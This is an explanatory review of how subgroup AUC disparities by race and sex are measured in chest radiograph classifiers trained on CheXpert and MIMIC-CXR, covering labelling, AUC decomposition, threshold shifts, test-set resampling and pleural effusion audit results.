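# Subgroup AUC disparities in chest radiograph classifiers across race and sex, and how debiasing changes them

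## Chest radiograph classifiers, the two findings and the patient groups

A chest radiograph classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray image and returns a score for each of several findings. A higher score means the finding is more likely to be present. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images. Some have been used in hospitals. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review by Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), describes a trial in which software that sorted radiographs by urgency cut the average wait for a report from 11.2 days to 2.7.

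A classifier that does well on average may do worse for some patients, so researchers compute its accuracy separately for women and men and for patients of different races. Much of this work concerns two findings, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly, and two public collections of radiographs from American hospitals, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

### Pleural effusion and cardiomegaly

Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Fluid absorbs more X-rays than air-filled lung, so it appears white. When the patient stands, the fluid sinks to the bottom of the chest and fills the sharp dark corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. A larger effusion whitens the lower part of the lung, with an upper edge that curves upward at the side. When the patient lies down, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and may produce only a faint haze.

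Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Radiologists commonly use the rule of thumb that a heart is too large if its shadow is wider than half the chest. Cardiomegaly is a matter of degree, and borderline cases are common. The rule of thumb suits images for which the X-ray beam passes from back to front. Portable bedside machines usually send the beam from front to back, which leaves the heart farther from the detector and magnifies its shadow.

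### From image to score

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain the parts of such a network. The image passes through many layers, and the last layer but one yields a list of numbers, the embedding. In DenseNet-121, a network common in this research, the list has 1,024 entries. The final layer multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

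score = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here the z's are the embedding, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A network for 14 findings has 14 sets of weights, all applied to the same embedding.

A foundation model is a network pretrained on very many images so that others can reuse its embeddings for several tasks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined one pretrained first on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest radiographs from India and the United States. With its embeddings, the model's developers needed only 45 radiographs to train a tuberculosis detector that did no worse than radiologists.

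Freezing a foundation model means leaving its weights unchanged. The user computes an embedding of each radiograph with the model and trains only a small classifier, often a single final layer, on the embeddings. Training can also adjust the foundation model itself, but this usually takes far more data. Outside users of the model that Glocker and colleagues examined could not do this, because its owners kept the weights private and offered an interface that returned only embeddings. Any information about race or sex in a frozen embedding stays there, and training can change only how much weight the classifier gives each entry.

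### AUC, thresholds and Youden's J

Suppose a classifier scores six radiographs for pleural effusion. The three with an effusion get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three without get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each image that shows an effusion with each that doesn't gives nine pairs. The images at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three images without an effusion, and the image at 0.4 outscores all but the one at 0.6. The image with an effusion scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

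The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all six scores would leave the AUC at 0.89.

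A clinic needs a yes or a no, so someone must pick a decision threshold, the score at or above which an image counts as positive. The true positive rate is the share of images with the finding that reach the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of images without it that do. Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives a true positive rate of 2/3, a false positive rate of 1/3 and a J of 1/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third effusion without adding false positives, which raises J to 2/3 and leaves the AUC unchanged. In both of their studies, Glocker and colleagues set a single threshold for all patients, chosen so that 20% of all images without the finding count as positive, and then computed the rates within each group.

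### Two datasets and their labels

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, collected 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital in California between October 2002 and July 2017. A program labeled the images from the radiologists' reports, without anyone rereading the images. It searched each report's summary section for phrases that denote any of 14 observations, and hand-written rules classified each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, "heart size is stable" is uncertain, because an enlarged heart can also be stable in size. An observation's label is positive if any mention is positive, and blank if the report doesn't mention it.

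MIMIC-CXR comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR*, listed every patient who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then gathered all their chest radiographs from those years. The dataset has 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients. About a third of the images come from portable machines, which make the heart look larger. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) added labels by running the CheXpert program and a similar tool, NegBio, over the reports.

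Anyone who uses these labels has to decide how to handle the uncertain ones. Irvin and colleagues tried five approaches, including ignoring uncertain labels, counting them all as negative, and counting them all as positive. They compared the results on 200 examinations that three radiologists had labelled by eye. The choice made no significant difference for effusion, with AUCs between 0.928 and 0.936. For cardiomegaly, treating "uncertain" as its own class gave an AUC of 0.854, significantly better than the 0.828 from ignoring the uncertain labels.

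Blank labels matter more. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), an expanded release of the Stanford data, counts 26,996 images with a positive label for cardiomegaly, 11,126 with an explicit negative, 8,095 uncertain, and 177,245 whose reports do not mention it. The share of images positive for cardiomegaly is 12% if blanks count as negatives and 71% if a study keeps only explicit positives and negatives. For effusion, it rises from 39% to 71%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, took the stricter approach with MIMIC-CXR, dropping both uncertain and blank labels. An AUC from such a study is not directly comparable with one that treats blanks as negatives, because its negatives include only images whose reports explicitly rule out the finding.

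The labels are also imperfect. Chambon and colleagues compared the CheXpert program's output with radiologists' own labels, using the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are true and runs from 0 to 1. The program scored 0.92 against radiologists who had read the reports but 0.35 against radiologists who had looked at the images. Both figures average over all 14 observations, several of them rare, and the image comparison covers only 154 examinations, so they do not give the error for effusion or cardiomegaly. In MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 reports. The program found mentions of effusion with an F1 of 0.97 and mentions of cardiomegaly with 0.86. For recognising that a report rules the finding out, the figures were 0.94 and 0.78, so the cardiomegaly labels are noisier. One sample report in the release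 reads "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion", but it is labelled positive with no mark of uncertainty.

Such errors would matter most if they were more common in some patient groups than in others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, pointed out that nobody had checked how well the labelling programs work for different patient groups, and that the reports may repeat doctors' uneven diagnoses. A subgroup AUC measures agreement with these labels, which may differ from the patient's true condition.

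### The patient groups

Race and sex come from hospital records. The original CheXpert release gave only patients' age and sex. A separate file with patients' race followed in connection with the race prediction work described below, and CheXpert Plus now includes race, ethnicity and insurance type. Glocker and colleagues (2023) describe race in both datasets as self-reported. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues write "sex" because the datasets do, and note that hospitals do not routinely collect gender presentation.

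For MIMIC-CXR, researchers look up race in MIMIC-IV, the same hospital's admissions database. Staff record race anew at each admission, and *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), which draws on the same records, warns that the entries for one patient can disagree. Researchers usually use the patient's most frequent entry, as Kim and colleagues do. Even a consistent entry may be wrong. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* surveyed 117 patients at one American academic hospital and found that the recorded race differed from the patient's own answer in 13% of cases.

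Many audits share one sample of CheXpert, with 127,118 radiographs of 42,884 patients whose recorded race is White, Asian or Black. Glocker and colleagues describe its make-up in their foundation model study:

| Group | Radiographs (share) | Mean age | Pleural effusion | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 127,118 | 63 | 41% | 12% |
| White | 99,027 (78%) | 64 | 41% | 12% |
| Asian | 18,830 (15%) | 61 | 42% | 13% |
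| Black | 9,261 (7%) | 56 | 33% | 20% |
| Male | 74,682 (59%) | 62 | 40% | 13% |
| Female | 52,436 (41%) | 64 | 41% | 11% |

The sexes differ little, but Black patients differ noticeably from the other groups. They are on average eight years younger than White patients, and they have an effusion less often and an enlarged heart more often. The sample also includes few Black patients. Glocker and colleagues' test set has 2,746 radiographs of Black patients, of which 563 show cardiomegaly, so an AUC for this group is estimated from a small number of positive images.

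The comparable MIMIC-CXR sample has 183,207 radiographs and a different racial mix, with 77% from White patients, 19% from Black patients and 4% from Asian patients. Effusion is less common there, at 27% for White and Asian patients and 16% for Black patients.

Both samples exclude some patients. The samples were first drawn for *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), which lists race as unknown for 28% of CheXpert patients and 15% of MIMIC-CXR patients. The study excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets record Hispanic identity in different ways, and it excluded groups too small to analyse, such as Native Americans. In all this work, race means the category in the record, which Gichoya and colleagues treat as a social, political and legal construct, not a measure of ancestry.

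### Race in the image

Gichoya and colleagues also produced the result that raised the most concern about these classifiers. They trained networks to predict recorded race from chest radiographs alone, something radiologists do not think they can do. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new images from the training dataset and between 0.91 and 0.98 on images from other hospitals. Obvious explanations did not account for this, as body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55 and disease labels alone with an AUC of at most 0.61. The networks could still predict race from blurred and noisy images, though less well, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Earlier work had already shown that networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest radiograph.

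Those networks were trained to predict race. The worry is that classifiers trained only to detect disease also learn to encode it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, tested this by training a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, freezing it, and replacing its final layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. Kim and colleagues did much the same with six foundation models that had never been trained on MIMIC-CXR, and the models' embeddings gave an average AUC of 0.94 for sex and 0.83 for Black versus White race. Such tests measure demographic encoding, which is how well race, sex or age can be predicted from an embedding.

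A classifier can encode race without using it to predict findings, as Glocker and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper. For example, an embedding could consist of two numbers whose sum indicates effusion and whose difference indicates race. A new final layer could then predict race perfectly, even though the effusion score depended only on the sum. The test by Banerjee and colleagues would be positive whether or not the effusion score used race.

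Still, the combination was alarming. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had reported that classifiers wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than other patients, and the other finding suggested a possible mechanism. One response has been to build a debiased representation, an embedding altered or trained to carry less information about race, sex or age. Researchers hope that a classifier using such an embedding will treat the groups more equally.

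Whether it does depends on several questions. Which groups have a lower AUC than patients overall, for which finding and in which hospital's data? Are the differences larger than chance would produce in groups this small? Do they come from information about race in the embedding, or from differences in age, disease and labelling? When debiasing narrows a gap, is that because AUC rose for the worse-served group, or only because it fell for the others?

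## How a subgroup's AUC deviation is computed and what it can hide

To find out which groups have a lower AUC than patients overall, auditors compute the AUC from each group's images alone and subtract the AUC computed from everyone's images:

AUC deviation of group g = AUC of group g − overall AUC

If a classifier has an AUC of 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 overall, the deviation for Black patients is −0.05, or −5 points. Auditors usually read a negative deviation as a sign that the classifier serves the group worse than the average patient. The overall AUC is computed from all patients pooled together rather than by averaging the group AUCs, so the deviation depends partly on the mix of groups in the test set. The deviation also doesn't show whether one group's scores are generally higher than another's, which matters once someone sets a threshold.

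### Variants of the measure

Chest radiograph studies report a subgroup's AUC deviation in several ways. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) compares each subgroup AUC with the overall AUC and reports the difference in per cent. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) defines the deviation in the text as the subgroup AUC minus the overall AUC, but labels its plots as percentage differences "from the mean".

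In their foundation model study, Glocker and colleagues compared Youden's J instead of the AUC and used the average across subgroups as the reference. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUC gap, the highest subgroup AUC minus the lowest. The gap cannot be negative and does not show which group is worse off, so the paper lists the best and worst groups separately.

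Suppose the classifier above has an AUC of 0.90 for White patients, 0.88 for Asian patients and 0.84 for Black patients. The same result for Black patients then takes four forms:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Closest published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC deviation | 0.84 − 0.89 | −0.05 | Gupta and colleagues, in their text |
| Percentage of the overall AUC | (0.84 − 0.89) / 0.89 | −5.6% | Weber and colleagues |
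| Distance from the mean of the subgroup AUCs | 0.84 − 0.873 | −0.033 | Glocker and colleagues, with J |
| AUC gap | 0.90 − 0.84 | 0.06 | Lotfinia and colleagues |

The distance from the mean is smaller than the deviation because the AUC for Black patients counts for a third of the mean and pulls it down. The overall AUC depends mostly on White patients, who supply most of the images.

Expressing a loss as a percentage of the AUC can make it look small, because a classifier that guesses at random already has an AUC of 0.5. The drop from 0.89 to 0.84 is 5.6% of the original AUC but 13% of its margin above 0.5.

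Matsuo and colleagues summarise the foundation model study by Glocker and colleagues as finding performance on pleural effusion 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. Weber and colleagues report a subgroup deviation of −12.54% for pleural effusion with one set of embeddings. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first concerns J at one threshold in CheXpert, relative to the average of the subgroups, and the second concerns the AUC in MIMIC-CXR, relative to the overall AUC. The second figure is also ambiguous, since the overall AUC in that test was 0.802 and the subgroup AUC was therefore about 0.70 if the deviation is a share of the overall AUC, or about 0.68 if it is in percentage points.

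A comparison of a classifier before and after debiasing needs the subgroup AUCs as well as the deviations. If a group's deviation shrinks from −0.05 to −0.03, its AUC may have risen by 0.02, or the overall AUC may have fallen by 0.02 while the group's AUC stayed the same.

### Why the overall AUC is not an average

As in the six-image example, the AUC is computed by comparing each image that has the finding (a positive) to each image that doesn't (a negative). Let n+ and n− be the numbers of positives and negatives in the test set, and n+(g) and n−(g) the numbers from group g. There are then n+ × n− pairs to compare in the test set.

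Now sort the pairs by the group of the positive, g, and the group of the negative, h. There are n+(g) × n−(h) pairs of each sort. Write P(g, h) for the share of them in which the positive scores higher. Adding up the correctly ordered pairs of every sort and dividing by the total gives

overall AUC = Σ [n+(g) × n−(h) / (n+ × n−)] × P(g, h), summed over all g and h

The weights in square brackets add up to 1. When g and h are the same group, P(g, h) is that group's subgroup AUC. When they differ, it is the probability that a positive case from one group scores higher than a negative case from the other. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proves this formula and calls the cross-group terms xAUC.

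The weights can be very uneven. In the CheXpert sample described in the previous section, about 61% of the pairs for pleural effusion consist of two images from White patients, and about 0.5% consist of two images from Black patients. If the subgroup AUC for Black patients fell from 0.9 to 0.5, which is chance level, and the cross-group terms stayed the same, the overall AUC would fall by only 0.002.

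Pairs of images from different groups count towards the overall AUC but not towards any subgroup AUC, so the subgroup AUCs can all be above the overall AUC, or all below it. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an extreme example. Within each group, every image with the finding scores higher than every image without it, but every image in one group also scores higher than every image in the group before it. With K groups of equal size, and the finding in half the images of each, the overall AUC is 1/2 + 1/(2K). With two groups, the overall AUC is 0.75 and each subgroup AUC is 1, so each group has a deviation of +0.25.

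The opposite case has occurred in breast cancer screening. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a classifier on mammograms from the United States and Britain. Its AUC was 0.838 on the American screening exams and 0.892 on the British ones, but 0.945 on both together. Only 0.9% of the American test exams showed cancer, compared with 31.4% of the British ones. By the paper's counts, about 77% of all pairs compare a British exam with cancer to an American exam without it. The published AUCs imply that the classifier ordered about 98% of those pairs correctly, partly because it generally gave British exams higher scores.

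Tsue and colleagues then retrained the classifier with cancers and non-cancers sampled equally from the two countries. The AUC rose in both countries, to 0.861 and 0.918, while the combined AUC fell to 0.920. Someone who looked only at the combined AUC would have concluded that retraining had made the classifier worse.

Such reversals also occur outside mammography. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of scoring how uncertain a language model's answers are, using four sets of questions. In 66 pairwise comparisons, one method had the higher AUC on every set but the lower AUC on some mixture of them.

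The average of the subgroup AUCs suits a score that users compare only within a group. A hospital that sorts all its radiographs into one queue by urgency also compares patients across groups, so the cross-group pairs matter too.

### Two groups with the same AUC and different scores

Take two groups, A and B, of equal size, each with the finding in half of its images. In both groups, the scores of positives and of negatives follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In group A the mean score is 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives. In group B both means are 0.8 higher, at 0.8 and 2.3. (These scores run outside the range from 0 to 1, which does not affect the AUC.)

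The difference between two independent scores of this kind is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2. A positive from group g therefore outscores a negative from group h with probability

P(g, h) = Φ((mean of positives in g − mean of negatives in h) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each sort of pair has a weight of one quarter, since the groups have equal numbers of positives and negatives.

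| Positive from | Negative from | Difference in means | P(g, h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.5 | 0.856 |
| B | B | 1.5 | 0.856 |
| B | A | 2.3 | 0.948 |
| A | B | 0.7 | 0.690 |

The overall AUC, the average of the four probabilities, is 0.837. Both groups have a subgroup AUC of 0.856 and a deviation of +0.018 (computed before rounding), so the AUC gap is zero and the groups are equal by any version of the measure.

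Now suppose the clinic calls an image positive if its score is at least 0.75. This is the best threshold for group A, halfway between its two means.

| At a threshold of 0.75 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 77% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 52% |
| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0.42 |

More than half of the patients without the finding in group B get a false alarm, compared with fewer than a quarter in group A. Group B's J is 13% below the average of the two groups, so a study that compared each subgroup's J with that average would report a 13% shortfall, while one that used the AUC gap would report no difference.

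The deviation also changes with the prevalence of the finding, even if the scores of positives and negatives stay the same. Suppose 20% of the images in A and 80% of those in B have the finding. Each subgroup's AUC is still 0.856, but most pairs consist of a positive from B and a negative from A, which the classifier orders well. The overall AUC rises to 0.908, and both deviations become −0.053. If the prevalences are swapped, the overall AUC falls to 0.753 and both deviations become +0.102.

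Tsue and colleagues found the same in simulations of two datasets with equal AUC. The combined AUC overstated the performance on each dataset when the one with higher scores also had more positives, and understated it when that dataset had fewer. Test-set resampling, which equalises prevalence across groups, removes the effect of prevalence but not the effect of the shift. In the first version of the example, the prevalences are equal and both groups still deviate by +0.018.

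Debiasing can shrink the deviations by changing the reference, without improving the ranking within any group. In the first version of the example, subtracting 0.8 from every score in B would raise the overall AUC to 0.856 and bring both deviations to zero, but the classifier would rank the images within each group as before. Some methods that remove race from embeddings centre the groups in much the same way.

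### Ranking differences and threshold differences

A classifier can treat groups differently in two ways. It may be worse at separating positives from negatives within one group, which lowers that group's AUC. Or it may separate them equally well in every group but give one group higher scores. The subgroup AUCs are then equal, but the error rates differ at a shared threshold.

Lotfinia and colleagues argue that a ranking difference requires a better model, while a hospital can correct a threshold difference without retraining. In the example, a threshold of 1.55 for group B gives it the same rates as group A, 77% and 23%.

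Their data suggest that, for race, threshold differences are more common than ranking differences. Across 117 models in MIMIC-CXR, the median gap between the race groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates was 12 false alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding. None of those models had an AUC gap between race groups larger than chance would explain. However, the test could typically detect only AUC gaps of about 0.08 or more, so this result does not rule out moderate differences in ranking.

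A difference in error rates does not by itself show which group is worse off, because a threshold that is low relative to a group's scores raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. In the example, the classifier misses 6% of patients with the finding in B and 23% in A, which benefits those in B. But patients in B without the finding are more likely to undergo needless follow-up.

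A shift in scores between groups is not always a fault, because it can correctly reflect a difference in prevalence. In the example, an image with a score of 0.75 has a 50% chance of showing the finding in group A but only a 23% chance in group B, so a doctor who trusted the score would overestimate the risk for B. If 77% of the images in B showed the finding, the same score would mean the same risk in both groups. The false positive rates would still be 23% in A and 52% in B. When prevalence differs between groups, a classifier cannot in general have both equal error rates and scores that mean the same risk in every group.

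Prevalence differs between Black and White patients in the chest radiograph data, as the table in the previous section shows. Weber and colleagues regressed classifiers' outputs on age, sex and race, and found that the scores differed in the same direction as prevalence. With one set of MIMIC-CXR embeddings, the predicted odds of an effusion were about half as high for Black patients as for White patients of the same age and sex, and the predicted odds of cardiomegaly were about 16% higher. The regression did not control for the true label, so it cannot show how much of these differences reflects prevalence.

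Statisticians often compare the groups' whole ROC curves, the curves whose area is the AUC. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, point out that groups with equal error rates at every threshold have identical curves. But groups with identical curves can still have different error rates at the same threshold. In the example, the two curves coincide, but each threshold falls at a different point on the curve for each group.

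### Measures that detect a shift

Subgroup AUCs leave out comparisons between positives and negatives from different groups. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparing AUCs across groups can mislead for this reason, and they measure how often a group's positives outscore the negatives of all the other groups.

Kallus and Zhou show that equal subgroup AUCs can hide a disparity between groups. Their example is a model that predicts coronary heart disease over ten years, with an AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. Men who developed the disease outscored women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it outscored men who did not in 73.7%. If doctors gave preventive care to the patients with the highest scores, they would overlook more of the women who needed it than of the men.

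A group can have the higher subgroup AUC even when the model disadvantages it in comparisons with another group. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on records from COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for White defendants. Yet the model correctly ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend below White defendants who did in only 60.4% of pairs, compared with 81.3% when the races were reversed.

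Several papers use such terms in their main measure, so their figures look like subgroup AUCs but are not. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) ranks each group's positives against the negatives of the whole dataset and reports the highest value minus the lowest. In the two-group example, this measure is 0.773 for A and 0.902 for B, a difference of 0.129, although the AUC gap is zero. The measure compares the groups only on patients with the finding. Ranking each group's negatives against all positives compares them on patients without it, and in the example the two values swap, so B does worse.

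*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) introduced a similar pair of measures for text classifiers. One compares a subgroup's negatives with everyone else's positives, and the other compares its positives with everyone else's negatives. For group B, the first is low (0.690) and the second is high (0.948), which indicates that the classifier scores B's images too high relative to A's.

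### Overlapping and intersectional groups

Most audits report AUC by race and by sex separately. For example, Glocker and colleagues list AUCs for White, Asian, Black, female and male patients side by side. Each patient belongs to both a race group and a sex group, so the five AUCs are not independent. If the classifier performs worse on women, and women make up a larger share of the Black patients, the same weakness can lower the AUCs for both female and Black patients.

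Decomposing the overall AUC requires groups that do not share patients, so race and sex need separate decompositions. A reference that averages all the subgroup AUCs counts each patient twice and shifts as groups are added. Suppose the classifier in the first table has an AUC of 0.89 for both women and men. Adding these two groups raises the average from 0.873 to 0.88, and the distance for Black patients goes from −0.033 to −0.04 with no change in the classifier.

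Reporting AUC separately by race and by sex can hide a problem confined to an intersectional group, one defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women. The AUC for Black patients is a weighted average over pairs of women, pairs of men, and mixed pairs. If half of the Black patients are women and prevalence is the same in both sexes, only a quarter of all pairs are between women. An 8-point drop in the AUC among Black women would then lower the AUC for Black patients by only 2 points, if nothing else changed.

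Computing AUC separately by age and by sex can also be misleading about which patients a classifier serves worst. For classifiers that detect any abnormality in MIMIC-CXR, Lin and colleagues found lower AUCs for patients over 60 and for men when they analyzed age and sex one at a time. When they combined the two, women under 60 stood out with a lower AUC. This reversal is possible because the AUC for women includes pairs of one younger and one older woman, which the AUC for younger women excludes.

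*SubROC* (2025) describes an audit method that automatically searches combinations of attributes for groups whose AUC differs unusually from the overall AUC. The method uses the same deviation formula as the chest radiograph studies.

Finer groups have smaller samples. In the CheXpert test set of Glocker and colleagues, splitting the 563 cardiomegaly images of Black patients by sex and four age bands would leave about 70 images per group on average. Chance also produces larger gaps when there are more groups and fewer images in each. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared races within hospitals, the average AUC gap had to reach about 0.066 before chance became an unlikely explanation. That threshold rose to 0.143 when they compared races within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band.

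### Measures based on precision

Some studies replace the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of images called positive that have the finding, and recall is the true positive rate. Researchers often prefer the area under this curve for rare findings because the many easy negatives do not raise it. But precision depends on how common the finding is, so a difference in this area between groups can reflect prevalence as well as the classifier's performance.

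Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 77% and a false positive rate of 23% for every group. In the CheXpert sample, the prevalence of cardiomegaly is 20% for Black patients and 12% for White patients, so the precision would be 46% and 32%, respectively. The prevalence of pleural effusion is 33% and 41%, so the precision would be 63% and 70%. Judged by precision, the classifier would appear to favour Black patients for cardiomegaly and White patients for pleural effusion, although it ranks the images of both groups equally well.

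The effect is larger when developers choose or train a model by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that, when prevalence differs enough between groups, AUPRC favours improvements in the group with the higher prevalence. This happens because AUPRC gives the most weight to mistakes among the highest scores, which come mostly from that group. A developer who picked the cardiomegaly model with the best AUPRC could therefore end up with one that improves most for the groups in which an enlarged heart is common, and an audit by subgroup AUC would show the result as a ranking difference.

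## Audits of single classifiers on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

Early audits of chest radiograph classifiers compared error rates rather than AUCs. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a DenseNet-121 on each of three public collections, including CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and on all three together. For each finding, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score and compared true positive rates between groups. They had race data only for MIMIC-CXR, where the difference between the race groups with the highest and lowest rates averaged 0.23 across the 14 labels. Hispanic patients had a lower rate than the median group for 9 of 13 findings, and women had a lower rate than men for 10 of 13. Some of the race differences probably rest on very few images, because Native American patients supplied only 0.3% of the images, which leaves roughly 100 or fewer in the test set.

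In their 2021 study of underdiagnosis, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues focused on the label "no finding", which marks a radiograph as clear. A false positive for this label is an abnormal image that the classifier calls normal.

A difference in error rates may only mean that one group's scores are higher, as in the example of groups A and B above. A later paper, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, reports error rates for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR images that show signs of this. Groups with higher false positive rates had lower false negative rates, which is what a shift in scores produces. The false positive rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 points.

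Glocker and colleagues also objected that the early audits tested each classifier on a random part of the dataset that had supplied its training images. Black patients in the test set were therefore younger than White patients, as in the training set, and had different rates of disease. The audits could not show whether a disparity arose because the classifier treated the groups differently or because the patients in them differed.

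### How test-set resampling works

Their answer was test-set resampling, which changes the test images and leaves the classifier alone. It works as follows:

1. Separate the test images by race.
2. Choose one mix of ages and one prevalence of disease for all groups.
3. Draw the same number of images from each group at random, so that each group matches the chosen mix. Put each image back after drawing it, so that it can come up again.
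4. Run the unchanged classifier on the drawn images, set the threshold on the whole new set, and compute the AUC and error rates for each group.

The CheXpert test set has 29,844 images of White patients, 12,152 of which show an effusion, and 2,746 images of Black patients, 897 of which do. Resampling each group to 10,000 images, 41% of them with an effusion, would require 4,100 positive images per group. Each positive image of a Black patient would appear between four and five times on average, while only about a third of the positive images of White patients would be needed. Matching on age makes the repetition more uneven, because images of older Black patients are scarce and are repeated more often.

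Matching subgroups on prevalence can change the overall AUC, but it changes a subgroup's own AUC only by chance. If a subgroup's AUC changes after resampling, the cause is probably a change in its mix of ages or in the mix of other diseases among its negative cases.

Resampling the test sets had its clearest effect on the "no finding" label. In the original CheXpert test set, the classifier wrongly labelled 23% of abnormal images of Black patients as "no finding", compared with 20% for White patients. After resampling, the rate was 20% for both groups. In MIMIC-CXR, resampling lowered the rate for Black patients from 25% to 21% and raised it for White patients from 19% to 20%. Much of the difference between the groups therefore came from the make-up of the test sets.

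### Pleural effusion with a DenseNet-121

For effusion, resampling had a different result. Glocker and colleagues trained one DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, and tested each on images of other patients from the same hospital, 38,240 in CheXpert and 55,262 in MIMIC-CXR. The AUCs for pleural effusion were:

| Group | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, resampled | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, resampled |
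|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Asian | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Black | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Female | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Male | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Overall AUC on the original test sets was 0.87 in CheXpert and 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR. AUC for Black patients was about 0.01 below the overall value at one hospital and about 0.01 above it at the other.

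The ranking reverses between the hospitals, but Black patients have the lowest AUC in CheXpert only after resampling. On the original test set they are level with White and male patients at 0.86, although the paper's text describes their AUC as lower on both versions of the test set. In MIMIC-CXR they have the highest AUC of the three race groups on both versions, level with women.

The reversal could come from the images each network was trained on or the images it was tested on. To separate the two, Glocker and colleagues tested each network on the other hospital's original test set. The network trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUC on CheXpert of 0.85 for Black patients, 0.85 for White patients and 0.87 for Asian patients. The network trained on CheXpert had an AUC on MIMIC-CXR of 0.90 for Black patients and 0.88 for White and Asian patients. Both networks did best on Black patients in Boston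 but not in California. The pattern follows the test images, so whether a network is worse for Black patients depends on the hospital where it is tested.

It is not clear what differs between the two sets of test images. The published counts offer little support for easier negatives as the explanation. A clear radiograph is easier to tell from an effusion than one showing some other disease. In MIMIC-CXR, 43% of Black patients' images without an effusion are labelled "no finding", compared with 39% of White patients' images. In CheXpert the shares are 17% and 14%. Black patients have slightly more easy negatives at both hospitals, so this cannot explain why their AUC is higher at only one.

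At a shared threshold, the classifier missed more effusions in Black patients than in White patients at both hospitals. It missed 28% versus 22% on the resampled CheXpert images, and 20% versus 15% on the resampled MIMIC-CXR images, even though Black patients had the higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR. Black patients also had fewer false alarms at both hospitals, so their effusion scores tend to be lower. Effusion is less common among Black patients in both training sets.

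Differences by sex were small. Women's AUC was about a point higher than men's in CheXpert and two points higher in MIMIC-CXR.

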